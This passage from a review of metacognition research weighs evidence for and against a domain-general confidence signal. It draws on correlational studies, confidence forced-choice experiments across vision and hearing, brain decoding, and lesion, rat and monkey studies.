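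The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A correlation of 0.31 in 96 people has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.48, and a correlation of 0.09 in 94 people has one of about −0.11 to 0.29, so the intervals overlap a lot. The researchers compared the first two experiments directly and found p = 0.04, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. In the last experiment, meta-d′ correlated at 0.24 for "yes" answers and 0.15 for "no" answers. Only the first correlation was significant, but the difference between them is small.

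Lee and colleagues' argument about sample size is stronger. Morales, Lau and Fleming used forced choices for both vision and memory and found no significant correlation, which seems to contradict the explanation. But they tested only 24 people, and Lee and colleagues calculated that a study of that size had about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation as large as the one they had found themselves.

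If yes/no questions do make confidence less informative, a transfer test that uses only forced choices could miss the problem.

### Do abilities fall into groups?

If people's metacognitive ability correlates more strongly between some pairs of tasks than others, the differences may follow a pattern. One suggestion is that people have one kind of metacognition for information from outside the brain, such as sights and sounds, and another for information that the brain generates, such as memories.

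Arbuzova, Maurer and Filevich (2022), in *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, compared 40 people's metacognitive ability across four tasks, with at least 180 trials on each. Two were forced-choice tasks with abstract figures made of lines, where people picked the brighter figure in one task and the figure they had seen before in the other. The other two tasks used a virtual throwing game. People swung their forearm on a pivoting bar and lifted a finger to release a ball, then chose which of two lines matched the angle of their arm when they released it. In one version they could see a line on the screen that moved with their arm, and in the other they couldn't.

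Movement involves commands from the brain as well as sensations from the arm, so the researchers expected metacognitive ability for throwing to correlate with metacognitive ability for both vision and memory. When people couldn't see their arm, the correlation with vision was 0.46, but the correlation with memory was −0.56, meaning that people who were better at judging their memory tended to be worse at judging their movements. The two versions of the throwing game correlated at 0.57. Vision and memory correlated at −0.17, which was not significantly different from zero.

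None of the usual theories predicts a strongly negative correlation between domains. If each domain has its own monitor, correlations should be near zero, and if the domains share one, correlations should be positive. The researchers excluded people whose accuracy or ratings were too extreme, which left 24 for this comparison. Their interval of −0.81 to −0.51 looks too narrow for so few people, and a rough calculation gives about −0.8 to −0.2. With 24 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.4 in either direction to be significant, so significant correlations tend to be exaggerated.

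They also report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without a correlation. The factor for the negative correlation was 6.5, so the data were about 6.5 times more probable if there was a correlation. For vision and memory it was 0.35, which favors no correlation by about three to one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no correlation, but the researchers call the evidence here weak.

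Larger studies have found more overlap. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, a preregistered confirmatory study, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tested visual perception, memory for recently learned material, and general knowledge about nutrition and about global economics. They adapted the difficulty of the trivia questions to each person. M-ratios correlated across domains even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. The domains shared up to 15–20% of their variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39 to 0.45.

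Surprisingly, the weakest correlation was between nutrition and economics. Both were trivia tasks that looked the same and were matched for performance, so transfer between them should have been easiest. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may have different prior beliefs about how much they know about each subject. Someone who reads a lot about diet might trust their guesses about calories but doubt their guesses about national income, whether or not those guesses are accurate.

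*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* looked for groups of tasks more directly, using ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland with between 253 and 547 participants each. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a few hidden abilities could produce a set of correlations. If a single ability were behind all ten tasks, every pair should correlate to the extent that both tasks depend on it. The best model had one metacognitive module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks, which the paper describes as weak domain generality.

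The studies with large samples agree that metacognitive ability overlaps somewhat between domains, but not on which domains belong together. Rouault and colleagues' meta-analysis found a gap between perception and memory. In the Grenoble study, however, the dot task correlated more strongly with general knowledge than the two memory tasks did with each other. Nutrition and economics also matched poorly. Rouault and colleagues suggest that metacognition might not be organized along the same lines as the tasks psychologists compare. For example, a visual task and a history task might depend on the same monitoring process because both have obvious difficulty cues.

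### How confident people are in general

People also differ in metacognitive bias, their general tendency to report high or low confidence. This bias carries over between tasks more consistently. In the Grenoble study, people who were more confident on average in one task also tended to be more confident in the others, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.39. For every pair of tasks, average confidence correlated more strongly than M-ratios calculated separately for each person.

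Other studies have found the same contrast, or at least the stable bias:

- *Domain-Generality is an Emergent, not Inherent, Property of Metacognition* tested 236 adults and 263 children aged four to seven in Vancouver, Canada. Bias correlated between memory and perception at every age, but AUROC-style sensitivity and efficiency were distinct in the two domains.
- *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* adjusted the difficulty so that people got about 71% of the memory questions and 72% of the perceptual ones right. Their average confidence on the two tasks still correlated closely, so differences in accuracy couldn't explain it.
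- *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* found that confidence was strongly domain-general in 330 people tested on memory, vision and general knowledge.

Confidence bias correlates across domains more strongly than metacognitive efficiency does, partly because bias is easier to estimate. In a 40-trial task, average confidence uses all 40 ratings. The M-ratio, which measures efficiency, depends on how ratings differ between right and wrong answers, and someone who is right 75% of the time gives only ten wrong answers. The raw correlations alone therefore don't show that bias is general and efficiency is domain-specific.

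Stable bias doesn't satisfy the transfer criterion. Someone who reports 80% confidence in every answer has a consistent bias, but their ratings don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Mood and optimism could also make people's average ratings similar across tasks.

Beliefs about one's own ability can also change separately from confidence in individual answers. The 330 people in the study of self-beliefs rated their abilities before and after the tests, and their ratings were much lower afterwards. But these changes were highly specific to each domain, even though confidence during the tests was general across domains. For example, someone who has just done badly on a memory test may lower their opinion of their memory but stay just as sure of their eyesight.

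### Correlations that are too high

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but other influences, such as people's state on the day, can raise them. Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiments did both tasks in a single session of about an hour. Fatigue or stress during that session could make two separate monitors look related, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben.

Rahnev found high split-half reliability but poor test-retest reliability, which means that a score reflects something real that often doesn't last until the next session. A researcher who uses the low test-retest reliability to correct a same-day correlation could therefore overcorrect, because the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. A bad night's sleep, for example, would affect both. Testing vision and memory on different days would help, although people's real abilities may also fluctuate.

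People's habits in using a confidence scale can also carry over from one domain to another. Two people whose confidence is equally informative may use the scale differently, with one spreading their ratings evenly and the other choosing the top rating most of the time. Because this bias is stable across domains, it will make M-ratios correlate across domains if it affects them even slightly. Rahnev found that the M-ratio depended only weakly on bias in his tests, so this effect is probably small, but earlier studies that he reviews found more complicated effects of bias.

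First-order performance can cause a similar problem. Guggenmos found that the M-ratio and other measures correlated with d′ across people. If skill on two tasks correlates, as it did for some pairs of tasks in Grenoble, that could explain part of the correlation between M-ratios. Adjusting the difficulty for each person doesn't remove differences in ability. In the study of anxiety and compulsivity, people who could distinguish smaller differences between sets of dots could also remember more pictures (|r| = 0.28), although the adjustment had given everyone about the same accuracy.

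The evidence is against general intelligence as a shared influence on metacognitive ability across domains, at least for perception. Rouault and colleagues report that perceptual M-ratios were unrelated to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, in several data sets, including one with about 1,000 people.

Mental illness may also affect metacognitive ability. Hohendorf and Bauer (2023), in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, reviewed 20 studies that compared people with and without psychiatric symptoms and matched their performance on the first-order task. People with symptoms related to psychosis were moderately worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the review found no evidence that this depended on whether the task was perceptual. However, only 12 of the studies concerned psychosis, too few to rule out a difference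 between types of task. A similar deficit across tasks would be expected if the symptoms impaired a general monitor, but it could also occur without a shared monitor if they disrupted attention to confidence ratings.

Similar task formats can also raise correlations. If both tasks use the same two keys and the same scale, someone who learns to rate quick answers highly can do so in both. The Grenoble researchers gave all four tasks the same format to make them comparable, and they acknowledge that shared features such as motor responses can make metacognition look more general. But changing the format between tasks can hide a real correlation, as Lee and colleagues warn. Running both versions on the same people would show how much the format contributes.

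Researchers can avoid some of these problems by trying to change people's metacognition instead of only measuring it. If training people to judge their vision more accurately also made them better at judging their memory, a bad night's sleep could not explain the improvement. Carpenter and colleagues reported an improvement of this kind, but Rouy and colleagues have contested it. Arbuzova and colleagues describe the evidence for such transfer as scarce and mixed.

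### Informative confidence without a correlation

People can meet the transfer criterion even if their metacognitive abilities don't correlate across domains. In Arbuzova and colleagues' experiment, the average M-ratio was 1.38 for memory, 0.84 for vision and about 0.65 for each version of the throwing game. An M-ratio of zero would mean that confidence gave no information about accuracy, so the typical participant's confidence was informative on all four tasks. Someone who scored 1.6 on memory and 0.5 on throwing would have informative confidence in both domains, yet would contribute to the negative correlation between them.

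The throwing game is the most interesting of these because nobody had played it before. It still wasn't a strict test of transfer, since participants had a lifetime of experience with moving their arms and did a few practice trials in which they rated their confidence and then learned whether they were right. Scores also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for each version of the game. Some participants may therefore have had almost no idea which of their answers were right, but the noise in the scores makes it hard to tell which participants these were.

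## Asking people to compare their confidence in two different tasks

Asking a person to compare their confidence about a sound with their confidence about a picture is a more direct test of whether the two have the same format. Correlations between people can't show this. If confidence is the common currency that Shea and Frith think a mind needs, people should be able to make this comparison about as well as they compare their confidence in two decisions about pictures.

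### The forced-choice design

In a confidence forced-choice experiment, a person makes two decisions in a row and then says which one is more likely to be right. *Confidence in incomplete visual search* (2025) lists two advantages over ratings: people don't have to translate a feeling into an arbitrary scale, and researchers can compare two decisions directly. Someone who would rate nearly everything 90% certain still has to pick one of the two decisions. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, mention the possible drawback that people have to remember how sure they were of one answer while working on the next. It is unclear whether this is harder than using a rating scale consistently for a whole session.

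Suppose someone is 95% likely to be right on half of their answers and 65% likely to be right on the other half, so they get 80% right overall. The experimenter pairs the answers at random, and the person chooses one from each pair. If they always choose the answer more likely to be right, 87.5% of the answers they choose will be right, compared with 72.5% of those they decline. If they choose the less likely answer in a quarter of the pairs where the likelihoods differ, the figures are about 84% and 76%. If they choose at random, both are 80%.

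Researchers run the design with pairs of decisions from the same task and with pairs from different tasks. If people's confidence about sights and sounds came in different formats, they would have to convert one before comparing them, and conversion errors would shrink the gap between chosen and declined answers. An equally large gap in both conditions suggests that the two kinds of confidence are already comparable, or that people can convert between them almost perfectly.

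### Comparing sight, hearing and touch

In 2014, de Gardelle and Mamassian asked people to judge either the orientation of striped patches or how fine the stripes were, and then to compare their confidence in two of these judgments. People did this as well across the two tasks as within one. But both tasks used the same kind of picture, so people might have relied on some visual cue that the tasks shared.

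*Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* (de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian, 2016) replaced the stripe task with a hearing task. On a visual trial, people saw two striped patches for a tenth of a second each and said whether the second was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the first. On an auditory trial, they heard two tones and said whether the second was higher or lower. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 80% correct on both tasks. Each person judged 400 pairs of trials, half of them with one trial from each task, and received no feedback. The analysis included 20 of the 24 participants.

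They didn't simply count right answers. For the visual task, they plotted how often a person answered "counterclockwise" against the actual difference in tilt. A steeper curve means that the person was more sensitive to small differences. They fitted one curve to the answers that the person had chosen as surer and another to the ones they had declined, then calculated:

gain = (sensitivity when chosen − sensitivity when declined) / average of the two

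| Task | Average gain, same-task pairs | Average gain, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 62% | 71% |
| Hearing | 39% | 30% |

A gain of 62% means the person was almost twice as sensitive on the trials they chose. People were better at judging their vision than their hearing, but the average gain over the two tasks was 50.5% in both conditions, so mixing the tasks did not reduce it.

The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which favored no loss from conversion by about four to one when the tasks were combined. The factor was 7.6 for vision alone and only 2.5 for hearing, where the gain had fallen slightly in mixed pairs. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

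*Cross-modal metacognition* extended the question to touch. It tested 56 adults and found that visual and tactile confidence also share a common scale.

Confidence in one task can also affect confidence in another when nobody asks for a comparison. In the experiments in *Confidence Leak* (Rahnev et al., 2015), people judged the identity and color of letters, and their confidence in one judgment carried over into the next. The researchers propose that people use their certainty about recent judgments to predict how good the next perceptual signal will be. This influence is easier to explain if both kinds of confidence have a similar format, although it could also come from a passing mood or a habit in using the rating scale.

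### Are people just choosing the faster answer?

People could pass the forced-choice test by comparing something other than confidence, such as response time, which has the same unit in every task. A person could choose whichever answer they gave more quickly, without estimating how likely it was to be right.

In the vision and hearing experiment, people answered faster on the trials they later chose. An easy pair of tones leads to both a fast answer and a confident one, but the difference in speed remained after the researchers removed the effect of the stimulus. It was about the same in same-task and mixed pairs. We would expect these results whether people use speed to judge their confidence or answer faster because they are confident. To separate the two, an experimenter could make people wait for a signal before answering, so that their speed no longer depended on how sure they were,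 or analyze only pairs with nearly equal response times.

Faivre, Filevich and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral, modeling, and electrophysiological evidence for supramodality in human metacognition*, give another reason to take response-related cues seriously. Besides finding that M-ratios correlated across the senses, they recorded people's electrical brain activity during a visual task and a task that combined sight and sound. Confidence in correct answers was accompanied by similar activity in both tasks, of a kind associated with preparing a movement before the judgment. A person might therefore feel surer when the response is ready sooner, whatever the task. But both tasks involved vision, so the overlap is less impressive than it would be between sight and touch.

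If people do rely on speed, that would be the weak domain generality that Mazancieux and colleagues describe.

People took longer to compare their confidence across tasks (650 milliseconds on average) than within one task (585 milliseconds), though the difference just missed significance. The extra time could be spent converting one kind of confidence into another. The researchers instead suspect fatigue from switching tasks, because the people who slowed down most in these comparisons also tended to slow down most in the perceptual tasks (r = 0.66). But switching could slow both the comparisons and the perceptual tasks for other reasons, and the correlation doesn't rule out a small conversion step.

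### Are people just choosing the easier question?

A person could also compare how hard the two questions look. A big change in pitch is obviously easier to judge than a tiny change in tilt, and someone who chose the easier-looking question would usually choose the answer more likely to be right.

Sensitivity curves can show whether people's choices reflected more than the size of the difference, which a simple accuracy score could not. If someone always chose the trial with the larger difference, their chosen trials would be easier on average, but at any particular tilt, say two degrees, they would be right equally often on chosen and declined trials. Both sets of trials would then lie on the same curve. The curve for the chosen trials was steeper, so people must have noticed something besides the size of the difference, such as a lapse in their attention.

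This control is imperfect because the orientation of the first patch and the pitch of the first tone varied from trial to trial, and some starting points may have been harder than others. A person could have noticed that a starting point was hard without noticing anything about their own attempt.

Wrong answers offer a stricter test of whether people judge more than the stimulus. If they judged only the stimulus, their confidence would rise as it got clearer, whether they had answered correctly or not. In the simulations by Mamassian and de Gardelle, confidence rises with clearer stimuli after right answers but falls after wrong ones. They say that real data typically show this pattern too. This happens because someone who answers wrongly about a clear stimulus usually had evidence that fell just on the wrong side of the cutoff between the two answers, so their confidence is low.

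### Standard scores or probabilities?

To put tilts and pitches on one scale, the model by Mamassian and de Gardelle divides the evidence by its noise, as in the standard score that Shea and Frith used as an illustration:

w = (s − θ) / σ

Here s is the noisy evidence, θ is the cutoff between the two answers and σ is how much the evidence usually varies. The sign of w gives the answer, and its distance from zero gives the confidence. If a tilt seems to be 3 degrees past the cutoff and σ is 2 degrees, w is 1.5. If a tone seems to be 0.8 semitones past its cutoff and σ is 0.4 semitones, w is 2, so the person should be surer about the tone.

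People might compare these scores directly or convert them to probabilities first. In simple tasks, we can't tell which they do from their forced choices, because both methods always favor the same answer. For example, with an unbiased cutoff and no prior expectations, a w of 1.5 corresponds to a 93% chance of being right and a w of 2 to a 98% chance, so people would choose the answer with a w of 2 either way.

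West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, used tasks that can distinguish between the formats. People sorted striped patches by orientation, or tones by pitch, into two categories and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers varied the contrast of the patches and the loudness of the tones to make the signals more or less noisy. In the harder version, one category's range lay entirely inside the other's. Even a stimulus in the middle had a 20% chance of belonging to the wider category, so someone calculating probabilities correctly would never be more than 80% sure of the narrower one.

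For both sight and hearing, models that scale the evidence by its noise fitted the ratings better than models that ignore the noise and, particularly in the harder version, better than models based on probabilities. The final analysis included only eight people, and earlier studies of vision disagree about whether people calculate probabilities, so the question is probably not settled.

West and colleagues' best model used the same kind of calculation for sight and hearing, but with different settings for each. If the settings differ, the same strength of evidence relative to noise can produce higher confidence for one sense than for the other. They tested how people arrive at confidence, but didn't ask anyone to compare their confidence about a sight with their confidence about a sound. The study therefore doesn't show whether the two are comparable.

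Faivre and colleagues studied confidence in single decisions that involved both sights and sounds. The models that best explained this confidence used a combined representation of the two signals. That is consistent with confidence having a format that isn't tied to one sense, but the brain could combine the signals before it computes any confidence. The result therefore gives weaker evidence about separate decisions than a forced choice does.

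### A common currency with the wrong exchange rate

People may be able to compare confidence across tasks and still systematically favor one task. In the model by Mamassian and de Gardelle, a person who underestimates their own noise multiplies their evidence by a factor β greater than 1:

w = β (s − θ) / σ

β makes little difference when people compare two answers within one task, because it raises confidence in both in the same proportion. But it can change which answer they choose when the answers come from different tasks. Suppose a person's evidence is 1.5 for a tilt and 1.2 for a tone, but β is 1 for sight and 1.5 for hearing. Then w is 1.5 for the tilt and 1.8 for the tone, so the person chooses the answer about the tone, although it is less likely to be right.

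One participant in the vision and hearing experiment picked the hearing trial in 86% of the mixed pairs. The researchers excluded this person, which makes sense for their analysis because it had only 28 chosen visual trials to fit a curve to. But a common currency would be least useful to this kind of person. The remaining 20 people split their choices almost evenly on average, though individual splits were as uneven as 138 to 62.

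Such biases can also appear across a whole group. *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision* (2018) explains that if confidence has a common mapping, someone who is right three times out of four in both touch and vision should be equally confident in both. It found that people were more confident in touch when what they perceived was ambiguous.

The relationship between confidence and performance can differ even between two versions of one task. In *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* (de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2015), people judged the average direction of moving dots. In one condition, the average direction was clearer but the dots' individual directions were more scattered, and in the other it was the reverse. People performed equally well in both conditions but felt more confident in one. Which one varied from person to person, but it was the same for each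 person when they came back a week later.

A tester should report how often people choose each task, as well as how much more accurate the chosen answers are than the others. If the two tasks are matched for accuracy, a split far from 50–50 suggests a bias toward one of them.

### When children can compare memory with perception

Studies of children are particularly useful because they test for both meanings of "domain-general". Baer, Gill and Odic (2018), in *A Domain-General Sense of Confidence in Children*, gave six- to nine-year-olds three perceptual tasks: judging number (which group had more dots), area (which blob was bigger) and emotion. Children who were better at judging their confidence in one task tended to be better in the others. Vo and colleagues had earlier found no such correlation between number and emotion in five- to eight-year-olds.

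In 2020, Baer and Odic used the forced choice with children. Baer, Ghetti and Odic (2021) report in *Perceptual and Memory Metacognition in Children* that children as young as six were as good at comparing their confidence in different kinds of judgment, such as number and emotion, as in two judgments of the same kind.

Memory and perception tasks are less alike. *Domain-Generality is an Emergent, not Inherent, Property of Metacognition* found that children aged six and older could compare their confidence in a memory decision with their confidence in a perceptual one, while four- and five-year-olds struggled. The study attributes the change to a shared metric of confidence that emerges by about age six. Younger children may also have trouble remembering how sure they were of their previous answer, but that should make it harder to compare two decisions of the same kind too.

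Even so, metacognitive sensitivity in that study was distinct for memory and perception, and the 2021 study found a similar result. It tested 110 children aged four to seven on remembering the colors of pictures and judging the sizes of shapes, and found no significant correlation between the two tasks on any of four measures of metacognitive ability. The children got about 70% right on both tasks, and their confidence was informative on average, with group M-ratios of 0.70 for memory and 0.58 for perception.

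I would not read much into the lack of correlation by itself. Each child had only 32 scored trials per task, and M-ratios calculated separately for each child varied very widely. If the scores had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15, and detecting that would take about 350 children.

### Why a common currency doesn't make abilities correlate

Two thermometers can both read in Celsius even if only one is precise. You could still use them to compare the temperatures of two rooms, though less reliably than with two precise ones. But you couldn't infer from one thermometer's precision how precise the other is.

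Baer and colleagues compare confidence to a statistical test, which can turn math scores or measures of social bias into the same kind of number. These numbers can be comparable even when the math data are good and the social data are poor. In people, the quality of the "data" might depend on how well a person can access the evidence behind a memory or a perception, and this access could vary independently for the two.

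A forced-choice experiment also compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't need people to differ from one another. Twenty people can therefore provide useful evidence about a common currency, though they are too few for a correlational study to provide much.

The same results would fit one monitor or several, just as two factories can make thermometers that use the same scale.

### Using confidence to decide when to set a reminder

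Outside the laboratory, people more often have to decide whether to trust their memory or set an alarm than say which of two answers they are surer about. *Intention offloading* tested whether confidence in perception predicts such decisions about memory. Its 138 participants compared two grids by the number of filled squares in one task and by contrast in another. They completed 150 trials of each task and rated their confidence after every answer. In a separate memory task, they could use reminders.

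In the memory task, people earned 10 points for each item they remembered unaided, or between 1 and 9 points for each item they remembered with reminders, which let them remember nearly everything. Someone who remembers 65% of items unaided earns an average of 6.5 points per item, so they should use reminders only when those items are worth 7 points or more. The researchers could measure both how often each person chose reminders and whether they chose them more often than they should have.

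Perceptual confidence was associated with how often people set reminders, but not with their bias towards or away from them. The association could reflect a shared confidence signal affecting a new decision. An earlier experiment by Gilbert found that people with lower perceptual confidence set more reminders, though the correlation was only −0.13, compared with −0.21 for confidence in memory.

But the researchers traced the new association to differences in ability. Adjusting the difficulty had kept everyone at about 70% correct in the perceptual tasks, but people's confidence still reflected their ability. If the less able people also had worse memories, they would have good reason to set more reminders. The measure of bias takes memory performance into account, and its link to perceptual confidence disappeared.

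The study still concludes that both general and task-specific signals influence people's use of reminders, but the evidence for a general signal is weaker than in the forced-choice experiments because it comes from comparing different people's average ratings. A closer test would ask each person to bet on either a particular memory or a particular perceptual judgment, then check whether they chose the one more likely to be right.

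## Looking for one confidence signal in the brain

Forced-choice experiments suggest that people can compare their confidence across tasks, but the results are consistent with either one monitor or several. Brain recordings allow a more direct test. If the brain represents confidence the same way in picture and memory tasks, researchers who can recognize high confidence from brain activity in one task should be able to recognize it in the other.

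### Training on one task and testing on another

In functional MRI, a scanner tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. A decoder is a program that classifies the resulting patterns. A simple one multiplies the activity in each cube (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A positive score means high confidence and a negative score means low. Researchers fit the weights and b to recordings from one task, then apply them unchanged to recordings from another. If the decoder still predicts confidence better than chance, the recordings must differ between high and low confidence in a similar way in both tasks.

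Morales, Lau and Fleming used this method in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*. They scanned 30 people and analyzed data from 24. In the perception task, people chose the brighter of two items. In the memory task, they studied nine items, then saw a series of pairs and picked the studied item from each. Both tasks used words in some blocks and abstract line shapes in others, so the type of item couldn't explain a difference between the tasks. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 77% for perception and 78% for memory.

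People rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high. They tested decoders in four regions that earlier studies had linked to metacognition. They also checked whether the confidence patterns could separate right answers from wrong ones in blocks where people gave no confidence ratings.

| Region | Trained on one task, tested on the other | Trained and tested on the same task | Did confidence patterns separate right from wrong answers? |
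|---|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal cortex (inner surface of the frontal lobes) | Above chance | Not significant after correction | Yes |
| Precuneus (inner surface of the parietal lobes) | Above chance | Not significant | No |
| Right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (outer surface, near the front) | Not significant | Above chance | Yes |
| Left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex | Not significant | Not significant | No |

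In the right prefrontal region, the decoder was 62% accurate within a task (chance was 50%) but did not transfer between tasks. The difference between its within-task and cross-task accuracy was significant (p = 0.028). In the precuneus, the decoder transferred, but the patterns it relied on couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, which the transfer criterion requires them to do. Only the medial frontal region met both requirements, and its result for right and wrong answers was not corrected for the number of tests.

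Oddly, decoders in the medial frontal cortex and precuneus worked better across tasks than within one. This may be because the within-task decoders were trained on only four patterns per person, compared with six for the across-task decoders. With so little data, a decoder could also easily miss a shared signal in the prefrontal regions.

Despite the shared signal, people were better at judging their own performance on the memory task than on the perception task. Their M-ratios were above 1 for memory and below 1 for perception, although their average confidence was similar (2.47 for memory and 2.62 for perception).

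### What else the decoder might detect

People gave confidence ratings of 1 and 2 with their index and middle fingers, and ratings of 3 and 4 with their ring and little fingers. A decoder trained on one task could therefore work on another by detecting which fingers moved, especially in the medial frontal region, part of which helps to prepare movements. To check this, Morales, Lau and Fleming had people simply press whichever number the computer highlighted in half of the blocks. They then searched the whole brain, leaving out areas where activity reflected only the button presses. Decoding across tasks still worked in parts of the medial frontal cortex and precuneus.

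Response speed is harder to rule out, because people usually answer faster when they are surer. An experiment in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* (Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung, 2025) helps with this problem. It recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 people, who first judged quickly which of two squares contained more dots, with no mention of confidence. They then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, and rated their confidence.

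The researchers trained a decoder to separate right answers from wrong ones in the dots task, using brain activity from 250 to 350 milliseconds after each response. Without further training, it also separated right from wrong answers about the tones, using activity from about 460 to 625 milliseconds after the response. Its scores also tracked people's confidence. Among the answers people thought were probably right, those they were less sure of were followed by activity more like that after an error.

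Errors were faster than correct answers in the dots task (0.43 seconds compared with 0.46) but slower in the tones task (1.27 seconds compared with 0.99). A decoder that had only learned to associate quick answers with errors would have done worse than chance on the tones. The result also suggests that the brain evaluates decisions even when nobody asks for confidence. However, the link with confidence was not significant when Davidson and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so the decoder may mostly have detected errors.

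### The same regions with different patterns

Many more studies have looked only at where activity changes with confidence. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of 47 brain-imaging studies with 2,215 participants, tested whether the locations reported by different studies were closer together than chance would predict. In both memory and decision-making studies, the locations clustered in the medial frontal cortex, the lateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, a region folded inside the brain. Areas near the hippocampus appeared only in the memory results, and a right prefrontal area appeared only in the decision results.

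Activity in the same region during both tasks is weaker evidence for a shared confidence signal than a decoder that transfers between them, because one region can represent confidence differently in different tasks. In the experiment by Morales, Lau and Fleming, average activity in the right prefrontal region changed with confidence to a similar extent in both tasks, yet the decoder trained on one task failed on the other. The differences between memory and decision-making are also hard to interpret, because most of the 47 studies tested only one of them, often with different kinds of stimuli, so the stimuli could explain the differences.

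Activity that changes with confidence may also reflect response time or difficulty, which the meta-analysis couldn't separate from confidence. Only 11 studies looked at how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, which is closer to what the transfer criterion requires. No region appeared consistently across those studies, probably because there were too few.

### Single neurons that respond to errors

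Caltech's *To Err Is Human* describes a 2022 study, led by Zhongzheng Fu, that recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of 34 people with epilepsy, using thin electrodes implanted to find where their seizures start. In one task, patients saw a color word such as "blue" printed in green and had to press the button for green. In the other, they saw three digits, such as 311, and had to press the button for the digit that appeared only once. Errors in the first task come from the habit of reading, while errors in the second come from distracting digits and positions.

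Activity after errors looked very similar in both tasks, but the same neurons also carried information about which task the patient had got wrong. As an invented example, suppose neuron A fires 6 extra times per second after an error in the color task and 2 extra after one in the digit task, and neuron B does the reverse. Adding the two gives 8 after either error, which is a general error signal. Subtracting B from A gives +4 after a color error and −4 after a digit error, which identifies the task. Different parts of the brain could therefore get a general signal or a specific one from the same neurons.

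Other recordings from inside the human brain found less sharing between tasks. *Cognitive Control* describes a study of three tasks involving conflict, meaning that people had to suppress a more automatic response. Decoders could detect conflict within each task but did not generalize to the other tasks. Conflict can occur without an error, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a general signal for one kind of monitoring doesn't guarantee one for another.

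Neither study measured confidence. Noticing that one has pressed the wrong button is easier than estimating a 70% chance of being right, and a brain could have a general error signal without a general confidence signal.

### Confidence neurons in rats

Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, come close to stating the transfer criterion as a requirement. They write that "an additional requirement for confidence representations to support metacognition is abstraction", meaning that the signal should arise whatever the source of the information and should guide several kinds of behavior.

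Researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while rats made choices based on smells or sounds. Individual neurons represented confidence for both senses. Their activity also predicted how long a rat would wait for its reward and how it changed its strategy on later choices. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* describes such a change across the senses. A hard decision about a sound changed rats' later choices about smells, and a hard decision about a smell changed their later choices about sounds.

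There is also some evidence that rats use activity in this region. Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence* describes an experiment that measured rats' confidence by how long they waited. When researchers shut off neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats no longer showed appropriate confidence in their decisions. A project report from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, describes neurons that became active just as rats gave up waiting. These neurons could help link confidence to action.

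Masset's rats meet the requirement of abstraction, but this doesn't show that they would pass a strict transfer test. Rats need training to make such choices, and the neurons could have come to respond to both senses during that training. Christensen, Ott and colleagues went further, reporting in a conference abstract that confidence neurons remained stable while rats learned to respond to new stimuli. However, the rats' confidence became better calibrated as their performance improved, so it may have been a poor guide when the stimuli were new.

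### What happens after damage

Studies of brain damage can show which parts of the brain confidence depends on, not only which signals accompany it in recordings. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven people who had lost tissue near the front of the brain in surgery for tumors or epilepsy with 11 people who had had temporal lobe surgery and 19 people with no brain damage. Everyone judged which of two circles had more dots and which of two words had been on a list, with 200 trials of each task. The table shows the average M-ratios.

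| Group | Perception | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No damage | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage were as accurate as the others on both tasks and no less confident on average. But their confidence in perception was much less informative, while their confidence in memory seemed unaffected. Anyone who proposes a single monitor for both tasks would have to explain why the damage seemed to affect only confidence in perception.

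It could do so if judging perception is harder, so that mild damage shows up there first. Fleming and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two tasks were well matched, but people without damage had a lower M-ratio for perception than for memory both in this study and in the scanning experiment. Finding patients with the opposite pattern would be stronger evidence for separate monitors. The study also had only seven patients, their damage extended into other prefrontal areas, and their memory metacognition may have recovered in the months after surgery.

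The patients' confidence still carried some information about their perception after the damage, with a 95% interval for the M-ratio of 0.28 to 0.64. As a group they would therefore pass a minimal test in both domains, even though they monitored perception much less well.

### Memory and perception in four monkeys

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* compared memory and perception in four macaques. In the perception task, the monkeys chose between two pictures by resolution. In the memory task, they watched a four-second video and chose which of two frames had come first. They showed their confidence by keeping a hand on the chosen picture while waiting for a possible reward.

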